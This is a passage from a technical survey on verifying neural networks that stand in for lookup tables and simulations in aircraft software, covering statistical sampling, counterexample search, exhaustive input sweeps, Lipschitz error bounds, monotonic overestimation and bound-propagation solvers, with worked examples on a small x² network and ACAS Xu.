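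The sampling tool RoMA adds random disturbances to a given input and records the highest score the network gives to any wrong answer each time. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, rescales them if they do not, and uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong answer's score would cross a chosen threshold. An extension called gRoMA repeats this for a random selection of inputs, averages the results, and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one.

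The guarantee depends on representative sampling, on operation staying within the agreed domain and, for RoMA, on normally distributed scores. Levy and Perl consider the last assumption the most critical threat to their framework. The fitted curve extrapolates from ordinary scores to rare ones, so it can be badly wrong if the scores are not normal. If no sample falls in a narrow region of failures, the fit does not reflect those failures, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that their method could then certify an unsafe system.

 

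If no sample falls in a narrow region of failures, the fit does not reflect those failures, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that their method could then certify an unsafe system.

Some researchers prefer sampling because, they say, exact methods become intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. Exact methods also require access to the weights, which the owners of commercial models rarely give, while sampling only requires running the network. The researchers report that on the ACAS Xu networks the sampling method RoMA came within 1% of an exact count of failures in under 16 minutes, while the exact count took hours. Their main case study, an automatic braking system, is a proof of concept and not a certification of a real product.

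Agreement within 1% is little help when the target is 10⁻⁹, a figure taken from aviation. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, while the zero-failure bound requires 4.6 billion. For a large vision network, there may be no better option than sampling. But a 300-neuron network that replaces a table is small enough for exact methods, and its developers have the weights.

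Sampling can still describe the overall level of risk well. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) compares collision probabilities from random simulation with upper bounds that are guaranteed to hold for the network over whole regions. The simulated probabilities have no such guarantee, but they agree with the bounds on where the risk is high, although the bounds mark out a slightly larger area.

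### Searching for counterexamples

A tester can move each input towards a larger error instead of only drawing inputs at random. The search starts at a random input, takes a step along the gradient, which is the direction in which the error rises fastest, moves the input back into the domain if it has left, and repeats. After a fixed number of steps, it restarts from another input.

For the x² network, the slope of the error is 0.5 − 2x when x is below 0.5. A search that starts at 0.1 and moves by 0.25 times the slope at each step reaches 0.175, 0.2125, 0.23125 and 0.240625. The error at the last point is 0.06241, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.0624. The search finds in four steps a failure that 50 random tests miss 13% of the time. The method works less well against a nearest-point table, because the table's output is flat within each cell and doesn't indicate the jump at the edge.

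A search can also stop at a small peak and never reach a higher one. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) exploited this weakness in *SoundnessBench*. They trained 26 networks to give wrong answers at chosen inputs while resisting gradient searches everywhere else. They then attacked each network with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, along with other attacks, and kept only the 206 counterexamples that survived. In the simplest networks, with ten inputs, 31 of the 40 planted counterexamples survived.

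These results show that a strong search can find nothing in a region where a counterexample certainly exists. They do not show how often hidden failures occur in practice, because networks are not ordinarily trained to hide failures. The search is still worth running before any proof, because finding a failure in seconds saves hours of trying to prove a false statement.

### What only testing supplies

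To find out whether a fuel table describes the real tank, an engineer has to pump in a weighed amount of fuel and read the gauge. Recorded flights can also show that a sensor produces values outside the assumed limits, or combinations of values that the simulation model never produces.

Operating data also shows how often each part of the domain occurs. An airline could have a proof that the error never exceeds 50 kg and still not know whether its gauges are usually wrong by 5 kg or by 45 kg. Tests on the aircraft's computer cover the compiled program, its running time and its memory use. Cima and colleagues list these among the things to verify after developers move a network from the training machine to the aircraft.

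## Running the network on every possible input

A grid sweep runs the network on every input it can receive, which is practical only if there are not too many. It has five steps:

1. List the values that each input can take, and form every combination of them.
2. Run the complete software on each combination, including any code before and after the network.
3. Look up or compute the reference function's output for the same combination.
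4. If the two outputs break the requirement, record the input and both outputs.
5. Confirm that the number of combinations visited equals the product of the numbers of values.

The last step catches dull mistakes, such as a loop that stops one value early and leaves a hole in the check. For the x² network with inputs rounded to multiples of 0.25, the sweep has five points:

| Input | Network | x² | Error | Within 0.06? | Within 0.07? |
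|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | No | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | No | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

With a tolerance of 0.06, the sweep records two disagreements, and because it checks all five points, the engineer knows there are no others. A search for a counterexample could stop after finding the first.

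### When a sweep is a proof

A sweep proves the requirement only if the deployed software can never give the network an input that is missing from the list. To see why, add three neurons to the x² network, so that it computes

N(x) + 100 max(0, x − 0.10) − 200 max(0, x − 0.11) + 100 max(0, x − 0.12)

The added terms are zero up to 0.10, rise to 1 at 0.11, and are zero again from 0.12 on. Every row of the table above stays the same, but the error at x = 0.11 becomes about 1.04. If the software first rounds each input to a multiple of 0.25, an input of 0.11 becomes 0 and the spike never affects the output. Without the rounding, the sweep would still find no failures, even though the error at 0.11 is 15 times the tolerance.

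The result therefore applies to the network and the rounding step together. Bak and Tran proved that a rounded version of the ACAS Xu system avoids every near mid-air collision when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, given perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight. They point out that this proof does not show that the original system is safe.

The rounding code must also return a listed value whatever it receives. Clipping handles numbers outside the limits, but a faulty calculation can produce the floating-point value "not a number", which ordinary rounding leaves unchanged, so the software has to intercept it. If the system switches between 45 networks, the engineer has to run all 45 on every possible input.

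### The complete table as training and test data

Separate test data guard against overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples, including their accidental errors, and does worse on new inputs. When the network replaces a table and the software rounds every input to the table's grid, there are no new inputs. Overfitting is then desirable, because the network's only task is to memorise the table.

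Christensen and colleagues, who swept the HCAS and VCAS tables this way, also used the complete table to decide when to stop training. They trained each network for up to 10,000 passes through its table, stopping early after 1,000 passes without improvement. Stopping early only saved computing time, whereas in ordinary training it also guards against overfitting. They trained each design five times and kept the best network for each part of the table.

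Developers can compare several networks on the same data and keep the best one without biasing its error count, because a sweep counts every disagreement with the table instead of estimating the number from a sample. If the sweep finds 200 disagreements for the chosen network, that count is exact, however many other networks the developers discarded.

All this depends on rounding the inputs. If a network runs on unrounded inputs, even extensive training on the grid points can leave spikes between them like the one above, which no check on the training data would show.

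### Jia and Rinard's experiment

Jia and Rinard added their rounding step to an already trained network as an extra first layer, the quantisation layer. They chose the rounded values to include every grid value in the table. Each grid point therefore rounds to itself, and the layer leaves the network's output there unchanged. All the training inputs are grid points, so training with the layer would have given the same network.

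They could not use the real ACAS Xu table because regulations prevented its holders from releasing it. Instead, they modified HCAS to accept all five inputs and generated a table from the modified version. The table's grid combines the 53,792 points of an ordinary HCAS network with four speeds for each aircraft, which makes 53,792 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 states. They then trained two networks for a single case, with five seconds until loss of vertical separation and a weak right turn as the previous advisory. The small network has five hidden layers of 50 neurons, and the large one has seven of 100.

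The angles and speeds are evenly spaced, so the layer can round them with a simple formula. The grid distances are unevenly spaced, but the gaps between them are all multiples of 5, so Jia and Rinard stored the nearest grid distance for every multiple of 5. The layer rounds the measured distance to a multiple of 5 and looks up the stored value. This doesn't always give the nearest grid distance. With grid distances of 500 and 510, for example, the layer first rounds 503 to 505, which is equally far from both, and may then choose 510. The sweep remains valid because 510 is also on the list. The layer added about 2% to the running time.

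The comparison method was ReluVal, a general solver that bounds a network's outputs over whole regions of inputs. Both methods checked property 9 of the standard ACAS Xu set, which takes many solvers the longest to check.

| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Stored numbers | 10,755 | 61,705 |
| Same advisory as the table | 96.87% | 98.54% |
| ReluVal, property 9 | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
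| Sweep of 60 states for property 9 | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Sweep of all 860,672 states | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

Jia and Rinard claim a speed-up of tens of thousands of times. This holds for the large network on the 60 states, where the speed-up is about 86,000 times. For the small network it is about 300 times, and a sweep of all the states is only 1.6 times as fast as ReluVal, although the sweep used one processor core and ReluVal used several. A single full sweep can also check any number of properties. The five scores for every state fit into about 17 MB, so an engineer could store them and check a new property later without running the network again.

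Going from the small network to the large one multiplied ReluVal's running time by 275 and the sweep's by 2.3. A sweep only has to run the network, so its running time grows with the amount of arithmetic in one evaluation. It also works for any type of network, and Jia and Rinard say the method suits any deterministic program with few inputs.

However, the two methods prove different things. ReluVal's result covers every point in a continuous region for the unrounded network, while the sweep covers the rounded system. The sweep is faster largely because rounding makes the problem easier.

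The figure of 60 states also looks too small. Property 9 covers bearings from −0.4 to −0.14 radians, or about −22.9 to −8.0 degrees. Two grid bearings lie in this range, −18 and −9 degrees, but an input between −22.9 and −22.5 degrees rounds to −27. Under Jia and Rinard's definition, the check must include every rounded value that a permitted input can produce, so it must include −27. With three bearings, two speeds for the system's own aircraft and three for the intruder, the number of states must be a multiple of 18, which 60 is not. The correct count is at least 90. Sweeping all 860,672 states avoids the problem and takes less than a second.

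Jia and Rinard give the times for this check but not its result. They also state the property as requiring a strong left turn, then describe checking the 60 states for a weak right turn. One of the two directions is presumably a slip, which would not affect the times.

Neither network would meet the stricter requirement of giving the table's advisory everywhere. The agreement rates imply about 27,000 disagreements for the small network and 12,600 for the large one. These rates come from the complete table, so they have no sampling error.

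Bak and Tran found that analysis was much faster with rounding for whole encounters too. An earlier analysis of HCAS without rounding had taken 227 processor-hours at fixed aircraft speeds. At the same speeds, their method proved a rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in 60.6 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or at most 2.2 processor-hours. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of rounding, because the earlier method can also allow for sensor errors and pilot delay.

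### Running the code that will fly

A computer rounds the result of almost every floating-point operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A network adds thousands of products, and two computers that add them in different orders can produce slightly different scores. If the two best advisories are almost tied, the difference can change the advisory.

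Many solvers ignore rounding effects to save time, which can make their results wrong. A sweep can include them by running the compiled program on the same type of computer the aircraft uses. The same program, on the same processor with the same settings, gives the same output for the same input, so any rounding in the sweep will occur again in flight. Jia and Rinard call such a result exact. The check is sound, meaning it never declares a false property true, and complete, meaning it always reaches an answer. They also accept an accurate simulation of the target computer in place of the hardware.

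They timed the network on a workstation using PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and processed many inputs at once. Flight software would probably process one input at a time with different routines, so the workstation run does not show how the flight software would round its results. An engineer would have to repeat the sweep on the flight computer. Even at a millisecond per evaluation, 860,672 states would take about 14 minutes. A new compiler or processor would require another sweep, but the engineer would only have to rerun the same program.

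### What a sweep costs

If the inputs can take k₁, k₂, …, kₙ values and one evaluation takes time t, the sweep takes

T = k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ × t

Jia and Rinard's small network took 0.384 seconds to run on 860,672 states, so t is about 0.45 microseconds. Comparing the outputs with the reference function adds to this time, but when that function is a table, each comparison needs only a lookup.

A network with a single 32-bit input can be run on every possible input without a quantisation layer to round the input, because there are only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, bit patterns. At 0.45 microseconds each, one processor core could try them all in about 32 minutes. For the x² network, only about 1.07 billion of the patterns are numbers from 0 to 1, so testing all of them would take about 8 minutes and would find even the spike at 0.11.

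Two such inputs have 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, combinations. The same core would take about 260,000 years to run them all, and a thousand cores would take 260. Each further input multiplies the count by another 2³², so testing every combination for a network with several inputs is practical only if the inputs are coarsely rounded.

Sometimes the sensor already rounds its readings. If two sensors each deliver a 12-bit reading and the software passes the readings to the network unfiltered, there are only 2²⁴ combinations, about 16.8 million, and running the network on all of them takes less than 8 seconds.

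### The price of rounding

Rounding the inputs makes the network's output jump at cell edges, as it does in a nearest-point table. In the x² example with a step of 0.25, an input of 0.37 rounds to 0.25 and gives 0.125, while an input of 0.38 rounds to 0.5 and gives 0.25. Without rounding, the network's output changes by only 0.005 between these inputs. If a noisy sensor reading hovers around 0.375, the rounded network's output will flicker between 0.125 and 0.25.

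The cells of a collision avoidance grid are large. When bearings are 9 degrees apart, rounding can shift a bearing by 4.5 degrees, which displaces an intruder 50,000 feet away by about 3,900 feet sideways. At 5,000 feet, the displacement is still about 390 feet. Bak and Tran count two aircraft at the same altitude as having a near mid-air collision if they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

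It is still unclear whether this makes the advisories worse. Jia and Rinard did not simulate any encounters. They argue that their rounding is equivalent to nearest-point lookup, which already gave effective advisories in simulation when used with the original table. This is reasonable, but it leaves out the states where the network's advisory differs from the table's. Simulating the rounded network would have covered those states too.

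Some evidence also suggests that a continuous network is better than nearest-point lookup. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues plotted the advisory for each position of the intruder. The advisory regions had choppy edges for the table and smooth edges for the network. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen later simulated 1.5 million encounters and found a probability of near mid-air collision of 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ for their single large network and 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ for the table. In one encounter from their later simulations, the networks alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near mid-air collision. They attribute such cases to better interpolation between grid points. If they are right, rounding to the table's grid gives up this advantage. Bak and Tran expect the loss from rounding to be small in most systems.

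The loss is easier to calculate when the reference function interpolates. Suppose a fuel table has neighbouring entries of 400 and 440 kg. Halfway between them the interpolated value is 420 kg, but a rounded network that matches both entries outputs 400 or 440 kg, an error of 20 kg. With one input, the worst error of such a network is half the largest difference between neighbouring entries. A developer can compute this from the table before training a network, and if it exceeds the tolerance, no network can pass with that rounding.

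Finer rounding reduces both the jumps and this error. Jia and Rinard suggest that rounding more finely than the table's grid might improve accuracy, because the network would then interpolate between the table's entries. If the developers leave the new points out of training, overfitting can again cause errors. The sweep would find those errors, but it would have to check more points. Halving the step for all five ACAS Xu inputs would multiply the number of states by nearly 32 if every input had many values.

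## Bounding the error between evaluated points

A network that runs on unrounded inputs can receive too many of them to try. A computer can still check the whole domain by evaluating finitely many points, as long as the error cannot change much from one point to the next. The Lipschitz constant K of a function f limits this change. For any two inputs v and z,

|f(v) − f(z)| ≤ K‖v − z‖

where ‖v − z‖ is the distance between them. For a function of one input, K is a limit on the steepness of its graph.

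We can apply this to the x² network by dividing the domain [0, 1] into n equal intervals and evaluating the error at their ends. Every input is then at most 1/(2n) from an evaluated point. No evaluated error exceeds 0.0625, so if K is a slope limit for the error, the error is at most 0.0625 + K/(2n) everywhere. To keep this bound within the tolerance of 0.07, n must be at least K/0.015.

The network's slope is at most 1.5 and the slope of x² is at most 2, so the error's slope is at most 3.5 in magnitude, and 234 intervals are enough. This bound is loose because both functions rise together, and the error could change that fast only if one rose while the other fell. The error's slope is 0.5 − 2x on the lower half of the domain and 1.5 − 2x on the upper half, so it always lies between −0.5 and 0.5. With K = 0.5, 34 intervals are enough.

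A loose constant becomes more expensive as the tolerance approaches the true worst error:

| Tolerance | Intervals with K = 3.5 | Intervals with K = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 234 | 34 |
| 0.065 | 700 | 100 |
| 0.063 | 3,500 | 500 |

With more inputs, the factor of seven between the columns applies along every axis. At a tolerance of 0.0625 the requirement is true, but no number of intervals is enough to prove it, because K/(2n) never reaches zero. At 0.06 the requirement is false, and a fine enough grid will contain a counterexample.

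The method also handles the narrow spike near x = 0.11 that the five-point sweep missed. The neurons that create the spike have weights of 100 and 200, which raise the slope limit for the error to 403.5. With only four intervals, the error bound is then about 50, so the network fails the check even though all five evaluated errors are small. Passing would take 26,900 intervals, and a grid that fine would include points on the spike, where the evaluated errors would reveal it.

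### From the weights to a bound on every cell

The patent that Simmonds Precision filed in 1999 turns this idea into a procedure for fuel gauging. Zakrzewski describes it for a network with one hidden layer:

1. Divide the input domain into rectangular cells, at least as fine as the table's own.
2. Compute from the weights a Lipschitz constant K_N for the network and another, K′_N, for its gradient (the list of its slopes along each input).
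3. Evaluate the network, the table and both gradients at the corners of every cell.
4. Compute a lower and an upper limit on the error within each cell.
5. Take the lowest and the highest of these limits over all cells.

If the resulting range is too wide, the engineer makes the cells smaller and repeats the procedure. *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (Zakrzewski, 2001), a conference paper on the same method, presents it as a check for undesirable behaviour caused by overtraining. *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications* later applied Lipschitz bounds to networks built from polynomials.

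For the second step, let uₖ be the output weight of neuron k, ‖wₖ‖ the square root of the sum of its squared input weights, and s₁ the steepest slope of the activation function, which each neuron applies to its weighted sum. Then

K_N = s₁ × (|u₁|‖w₁‖ + |u₂|‖w₂‖ + … )

Zakrzewski uses smooth S-shaped activation functions. The value of s₁ is 1 for the hyperbolic tangent and 1/4 for the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For a ReLU it is 1, so the formula gives 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1.5 for the x² network, which is exactly right. An alternative formula multiplies the norms of the two weight matrices and gives 1.58. Zakrzewski recommends computing every variant and keeping the lowest.

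K_N is enough to limit the network's output, which matters to any software that uses it. Let ȳ be the average output at the corners of a cell, and D the average distance from one corner to all the corners, including itself. No point in the cell has a larger average distance to the corners. Averaging the Lipschitz inequalities for all the corners gives the value bound:

ȳ − K_N D ≤ N(x) ≤ ȳ + K_N D

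For a cell with sides 3 and 4, the distances are 0, 3, 4 and 5, so D = 3.

The same argument works for the error if K_N + K_g replaces K_N, where K_g is the table's Lipschitz constant. This is the wasteful sum that led to 234 intervals. Zakrzewski's sharper bound uses the gradients:

ē + G_min D − ½(K′_N + K′_g)D₂ ≤ N(x) − g(x) ≤ ē + G_max D + ½(K′_N + K′_g)D₂

- ē is the average error at the corners.
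- G_max and G_min are the largest and smallest slopes of the error at the corners, over all directions that lead into the cell.
- D₂ is the average squared distance from one corner to all the corners, or half the sum of the squared side lengths.
- K′_N and K′_g limit how fast the two gradients can change within the cell.

The table's part of the bound can be computed without calculus. Along an edge of a cell, the slope of the interpolated table is the difference between two entries divided by the step, and K′_g is computed from the differences between such slopes. The interpolated table has kinks at the edges of its cells, so each cell used in the check must lie within a single table cell.

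We can try the bound on the x² network by dividing the domain into ten intervals. On the interval from 0.2 to 0.3, the error is 0.06 at both ends and rises into the interval with a slope of 0.1 from either side. D is 0.05 and D₂ is 0.005. Within the interval, the slope of the network is constant and that of x² changes at a rate of 2, so K′_N = 0 and K′_g = 2. The upper limit is therefore 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.05 + ½ × 2 × 0.005 = 0.07. This equals the tolerance, and no other interval has a higher limit, so ten intervals are enough. Twelve give a limit of 0.0694.

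This improves on the earlier counts because the gradient of the error already reflects the cancellation between the two slopes. The separately computed constants multiply only D₂, which falls to a quarter when the sides of the cell halve. However, the slope of a ReLU network jumps wherever a neuron switches, so K′_N does not exist for a cell that contains a switch. The example works because its only switch inside the domain, at 0.5, lies on the boundary between two intervals. A network with 300 neurons and five inputs has too many switches for the cells to avoid, although the value bound still applies to it.

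The weight formulas also tend to overestimate. They add absolute values, which assumes that every neuron is steepest at the same input and that all of them push the output in the same direction. In the network with the spike, the true slope never exceeds 100.5, but the formula gives 401.5. Zakrzewski suggests recomputing the constants for each cell, because an S-shaped neuron is nearly flat for most inputs and adds little to the slope there. He also says that the method extends easily to more hidden layers, but the overestimates can multiply from layer to layer. If each of six layers doubled the estimate, the constant would be 64 times too large. Bounding each neuron's outputs over a region, as solvers do, overestimates much less.

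### An estimator fed by noisy sensors

When the network receives simulated sensor readings h(x) with noise η instead of the tank's state x, Zakrzewski splits its error into two parts:

|N(h(x) + η) − g(x)| ≤ |N(h(x) + η) − N(h(x))| + |N(h(x)) − g(x)|

The first part is at most K_N η_max, where η_max is the length of the longest permitted noise vector. The second compares two noise-free functions of the state, so the cell-by-cell procedure applies to it. The composite function N(h(x)) has the Lipschitz constant K_N K_h, and its gradient has the constant K_N K′_h + K′_N K_h². Any overestimates of the separate constants multiply in these products.

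This is a worst-case analysis, in which every sensor's error may be at its limit at once. Nine sensors that can each be wrong by one unit have an η_max of 3 units, even if they are hardly ever all at their limits together. Smaller cells do not reduce this part.

Suppose the x² network receives x with noise of up to 0.004. The noise part is 1.5 × 0.004 = 0.006, which leaves 0.0015 of the original margin of 0.0075. With the slope limit of 3.5, the number of intervals needed rises from 234 to 1,167. Noise of up to 0.005 leaves no margin, so the method cannot prove the requirement, even though it still holds because the largest error is exactly 0.07.

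The simulation model can be wrong too. Zakrzewski suggests widening the noise limits to include any difference between the simulated and real readings. He also stores both h and g as interpolated tables so that their slopes are easy to compute, and sets aside the interpolation error as something the industry already understands. This error can be significant. Interpolating x² with a step of 0.25 causes errors of up to 0.0156, about twice the margin in the example.

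### Whether the network is as easy to certify as the table

Zakrzewski argues that, with his procedure, a trained network should be no harder to certify than a table. The only real difference he sees for certification is that an engineer cannot read the limits of a network's output from its weights, and the procedure supplies those limits. If it also shows that the error is close enough to zero, he considers the network and the table equivalent.

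If the authority accepts the table and the network never differs from it by more than ε, the only new risk in the output values is an error of at most ε. But the engineer has to certify the table first and then the comparison, so a network that replaces a table always takes more work to certify than the table alone.

Part of that work is making sure the checking program is correct. Zakrzewski assumes exact arithmetic and leaves rounding to be settled during certification. Because the authority might want the routine that computes matrix norms certified, he also offers a cruder formula that uses only elementary arithmetic. The patent contains errors. In one place, it gives the overall upper limit as the smallest of the cells' lower limits, so a programmer who copied the formula would get a wrong answer. Under its claims, the software also counts as verified once the procedure has determined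 the bounds. But every network of this kind has finite bounds, however badly it fits the table, so verification also requires comparing the bounds with a tolerance.

Zakrzewski himself raises the most serious qualification in a later paper, *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks* (2004). He writes that the computation required by the deterministic method grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which limits it to low-dimensional cases. He turned to random sampling, and a related patent application, *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, describes using confidence intervals to reduce the number of samples. Random sampling avoids this growth but gives up the guarantee for every input. His original claim is therefore reasonable for a small network with few inputs, but much less so in general.

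### When the reference is a slow simulation

With a table or a formula, an engineer can calculate how fast the reference function changes. A simulation code may return only one output per run, and no finite number of runs can rule out a spike between the tested inputs. The runs give only a lower bound on the steepest slope. If the code computed x² and an engineer ran it at multiples of 0.25 from 0 to 1, the steepest slope between neighbouring results would be 1.75, while the true maximum is 2. To cover the inputs in between, the engineer has to assume something about the code.

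Gauffriau and colleagues, who worked with Airbus, assume that the output never decreases when an input increases. Braking distance, for example, rises with speed. They cover the domain with boxes and run the code at the highest corner of each box. The value b that it returns becomes a target for the network at the lowest corner, a. They call the pairs (a, b) majoring points. If the network never decreases either, and N(a) ≥ b for every box, then for any x in a box

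N(x) ≥ N(a) ≥ b ≥ g(x)

so the network overestimates the reference function everywhere.

A network's output never decreases as its inputs increase if its weights are nonnegative and its activation function never decreases. ReLU neurons with nonnegative weights can only produce convex functions, so the researchers use the hyperbolic tangent. During training, they set any negative weight to zero after each step. Their loss function uses a value slightly above each target and penalises outputs that are too low more heavily than outputs that are too high. Training can still fail, so they check afterwards that N(a) ≥ b at every majoring point, and train a larger network if the check fails. The guarantee depends on this finite check and on both functions never decreasing, not on how well the training went.

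To pass this check, a network must systematically overestimate the function. The x² network never underestimates x² and has nonnegative weights, but it fails with four boxes. The target at 0.75 is g(1) = 1, and the network outputs 0.625 there, so its output would need to be 0.375 higher. With 200 boxes, an increase of 0.0075 is enough.

The same assumption can also give a two-sided bound. In a box with lowest corner a and highest corner c, the error lies between N(a) − g(c) and N(c) − g(a). For the x² network, 200 intervals bring the upper limit to exactly 0.07. This is slightly fewer than the 234 intervals required with separate slope limits, and the bound doesn't require a slope limit for the reference function.

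For their six-input aircraft code, Gauffriau and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 64 neurons, and tested the first three in this table on 75,000 random inputs:

| Training targets | Root mean squared error | Test inputs overestimated | Guaranteed to overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference values | 3.3 | 65.1% | No |
| Reference values plus 300 | 302.6 | 100% | No |
| Majoring points on a grid | 309.3 | 100% | Yes |
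| Majoring points adapted to the data | 445.7 | Not reported | Yes |

The guarantee raised the error by a factor of about 94. Most of the increase comes from the size of the boxes. The 150,000 grid points allow only about seven values for each of six inputs, and the target at a majoring point was on average 262.7 above the reference value there. Adding 300 to every reference value produced almost the same error and no observed failures, but provided no proof. The adapted points come from repeatedly splitting a box while the function differs too much between its corners. This reduced the number of points to 110,000 but increased the error.

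On the aircraft, software compares the output with a threshold and takes an action only if the result shows that the action is safe. An overestimate makes the aircraft take the action less often. The researchers call the results acceptable for this purpose, but they do not give the range of the output, so an error of 309 is hard to judge. The guarantee also depends entirely on the assumption that the output never falls as the inputs rise. Testing cannot confirm this assumption, although two runs could disprove it, so the evidence has to come from the physics or from the code itself.

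*Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022), a later presentation, no longer requires the network to be monotonic. The corner values still bound the reference function in each cell, while a solver bounds the network's output. The solver can split a cell without rerunning the reference code, which helps when each run is slow, but splitting tightens only the bounds on the network. The spacing of the original runs still determines how tightly the method can bound the reference function.

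### Shifting the network upwards

Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta (2020), in *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*, make no assumption about the shape of either function and give only a statistical guarantee. After training, they run the network and the reference code on a separate calibration set, find the network's largest underestimate, t, and add t to every output of the network, so that it no longer underestimates the reference code on any calibration input.

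An ordinary confidence bound requires the network to be fixed before the tests, but this network depends on the shift t, which comes from the test results. The theorem therefore covers all possible shifts at once. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, every shifted network's failure probability is at most its observed failure rate on that set plus a small remainder.

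Ducoffe reports results for braking distance with 544,000 training inputs and 181,000 each for calibration and testing. Before the shift, the networks had a mean squared error of 5.3 to 5.7 and underestimated the distance more than half the time. After the shift, the theorem bounded the probability of an underestimate by 4 × 10⁻⁴, with δ = 10⁻⁹. The lowest mean squared error after the shift was 94, for a network trained with a loss function that accounted for the shift, compared with 112 and 142 for networks trained with two other loss functions.

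When the shift equals the largest observed underestimate, a simpler argument gives a tighter limit. The failure probability can exceed p only if none of the n calibration inputs fell in the worst fraction p of cases, which has probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this bound equal to δ = 10⁻⁹ with n = 181,000 gives p of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, roughly a quarter of the reported limit. The theorem is more useful for a smaller shift that leaves a few underestimates, because the simpler argument does not cover that case.

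Even the tighter limit allows about one underestimate in 9,000 inputs, and it applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set. Ducoffe notes that if the inputs are sampled uniformly, the result depends on the domain the developer chose, and that certification authorities want the domain to include more than the expected operating conditions.

A single shift also adds the same distance to a short stop as to a long one, although the network may be much less accurate for one of them. *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (Dubey, 2026) reports a similar difficulty with networks that replace calculations in particle physics. Conformal prediction, a related way of setting error margins from held-out data, struggled to give margins that were right locally, so Dubey and colleagues developed a version that learns margins for different parts of the input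 space, though these are still statistical.

*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, another recent paper, keeps the guarantee for every input. It computes formal bounds on a network's error using certified first-order models, which approximate the original system with linear functions. The method is adaptive and can run in parallel. An engineer can then use the network in place of the original system and treat the remaining error as a bounded disturbance.

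## Proving a bound over whole regions with a solver

A solver takes the network's weights, a region of inputs and a description of the violation, such as an error above 0.07. It returns "proved", a counterexample, or "unknown", which means the requirement may hold throughout the region or fail somewhere in it. The solver tracks the region through the network neuron by neuron, whereas the Lipschitz method reduces the whole network to one or two constants. The main algorithms differ in how much detail they keep as they do this, and so in how often they return "unknown".

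### Interval arithmetic

The simplest algorithm replaces every number in the calculation by a range. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, list the rules that their solver uses:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- w × [a, b] = [wa, wb] if the weight w is positive or zero, and [wb, wa] if it is negative
- max(0, [a, b]) = [max(0, a), max(0, b)]

Applying them layer by layer gives a range that contains every output the network can produce for the region. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice, once for the lower limits and once for the upper.

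For the x² network on the whole domain, the first neuron's output lies in [0, 1]. The second neuron receives x − 0.5, which lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so its output lies in [0, 0.5]. The network's output therefore lies in 0.5 × [0, 1] + [0, 0.5] = [0, 1]. x² also lies in [0, 1], so subtracting the two ranges gives [−1, 1] for the error. The true range of the error is [0, 0.0625], which is within a tolerance of 0.07, but the computed range is too wide to prove this, so the answer is "unknown".

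The upper limit of 1 combines the network's output at x = 1 with the value of x² at x = 0, although no single input produces both. Lemesle and colleagues give a simpler example. If x lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−2, 2], because it treats the two terms as if they could vary independently.

Narrower regions reduce this effect. The network's weights are nonnegative, so interval arithmetic evaluates it at the same corners as the earlier bound for functions that never decrease, and the proof again needs 200 equal intervals.

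### Linear bound propagation

The next algorithm tracks how each quantity depends on the inputs. It bounds each neuron's output from below and above with two linear formulas instead of two constants. CROWN and DeepPoly are the best-known versions.

Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z lies between l and u. If l is at least zero, the neuron is on throughout the region and its output is exactly z. If u is at most zero, the neuron is off and its output is exactly 0. Otherwise the neuron is undecided, and two lines enclose its output:

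λz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the neuron's outputs at the two ends of the range. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope λ from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound. A common rule sets λ to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise. α-CROWN instead uses gradient ascent to search for the slopes that give the tightest final bound, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

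CROWN works backwards from the expression to be bounded. It replaces each neuron's output with one of its two lines, writes the sums in those lines in terms of the previous layer's outputs, and repeats this until only the inputs remain. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line where a neuron's coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative. The result is a linear formula in the inputs, whose largest value over a box is easy to find by setting each input to whichever limit makes its term larger. The lines for a neuron depend on l and u, so the solver first has to bound each undecided neuron's sum in the same way.

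In the x² network, the second neuron has l = −0.5 and u = 0.5. Its upper line is 0.5(z + 0.5), which equals 0.5x, and its lower line is λ(x − 0.5). The whole network therefore satisfies

0.5x + λ(x − 0.5) ≤ N(x) ≤ x

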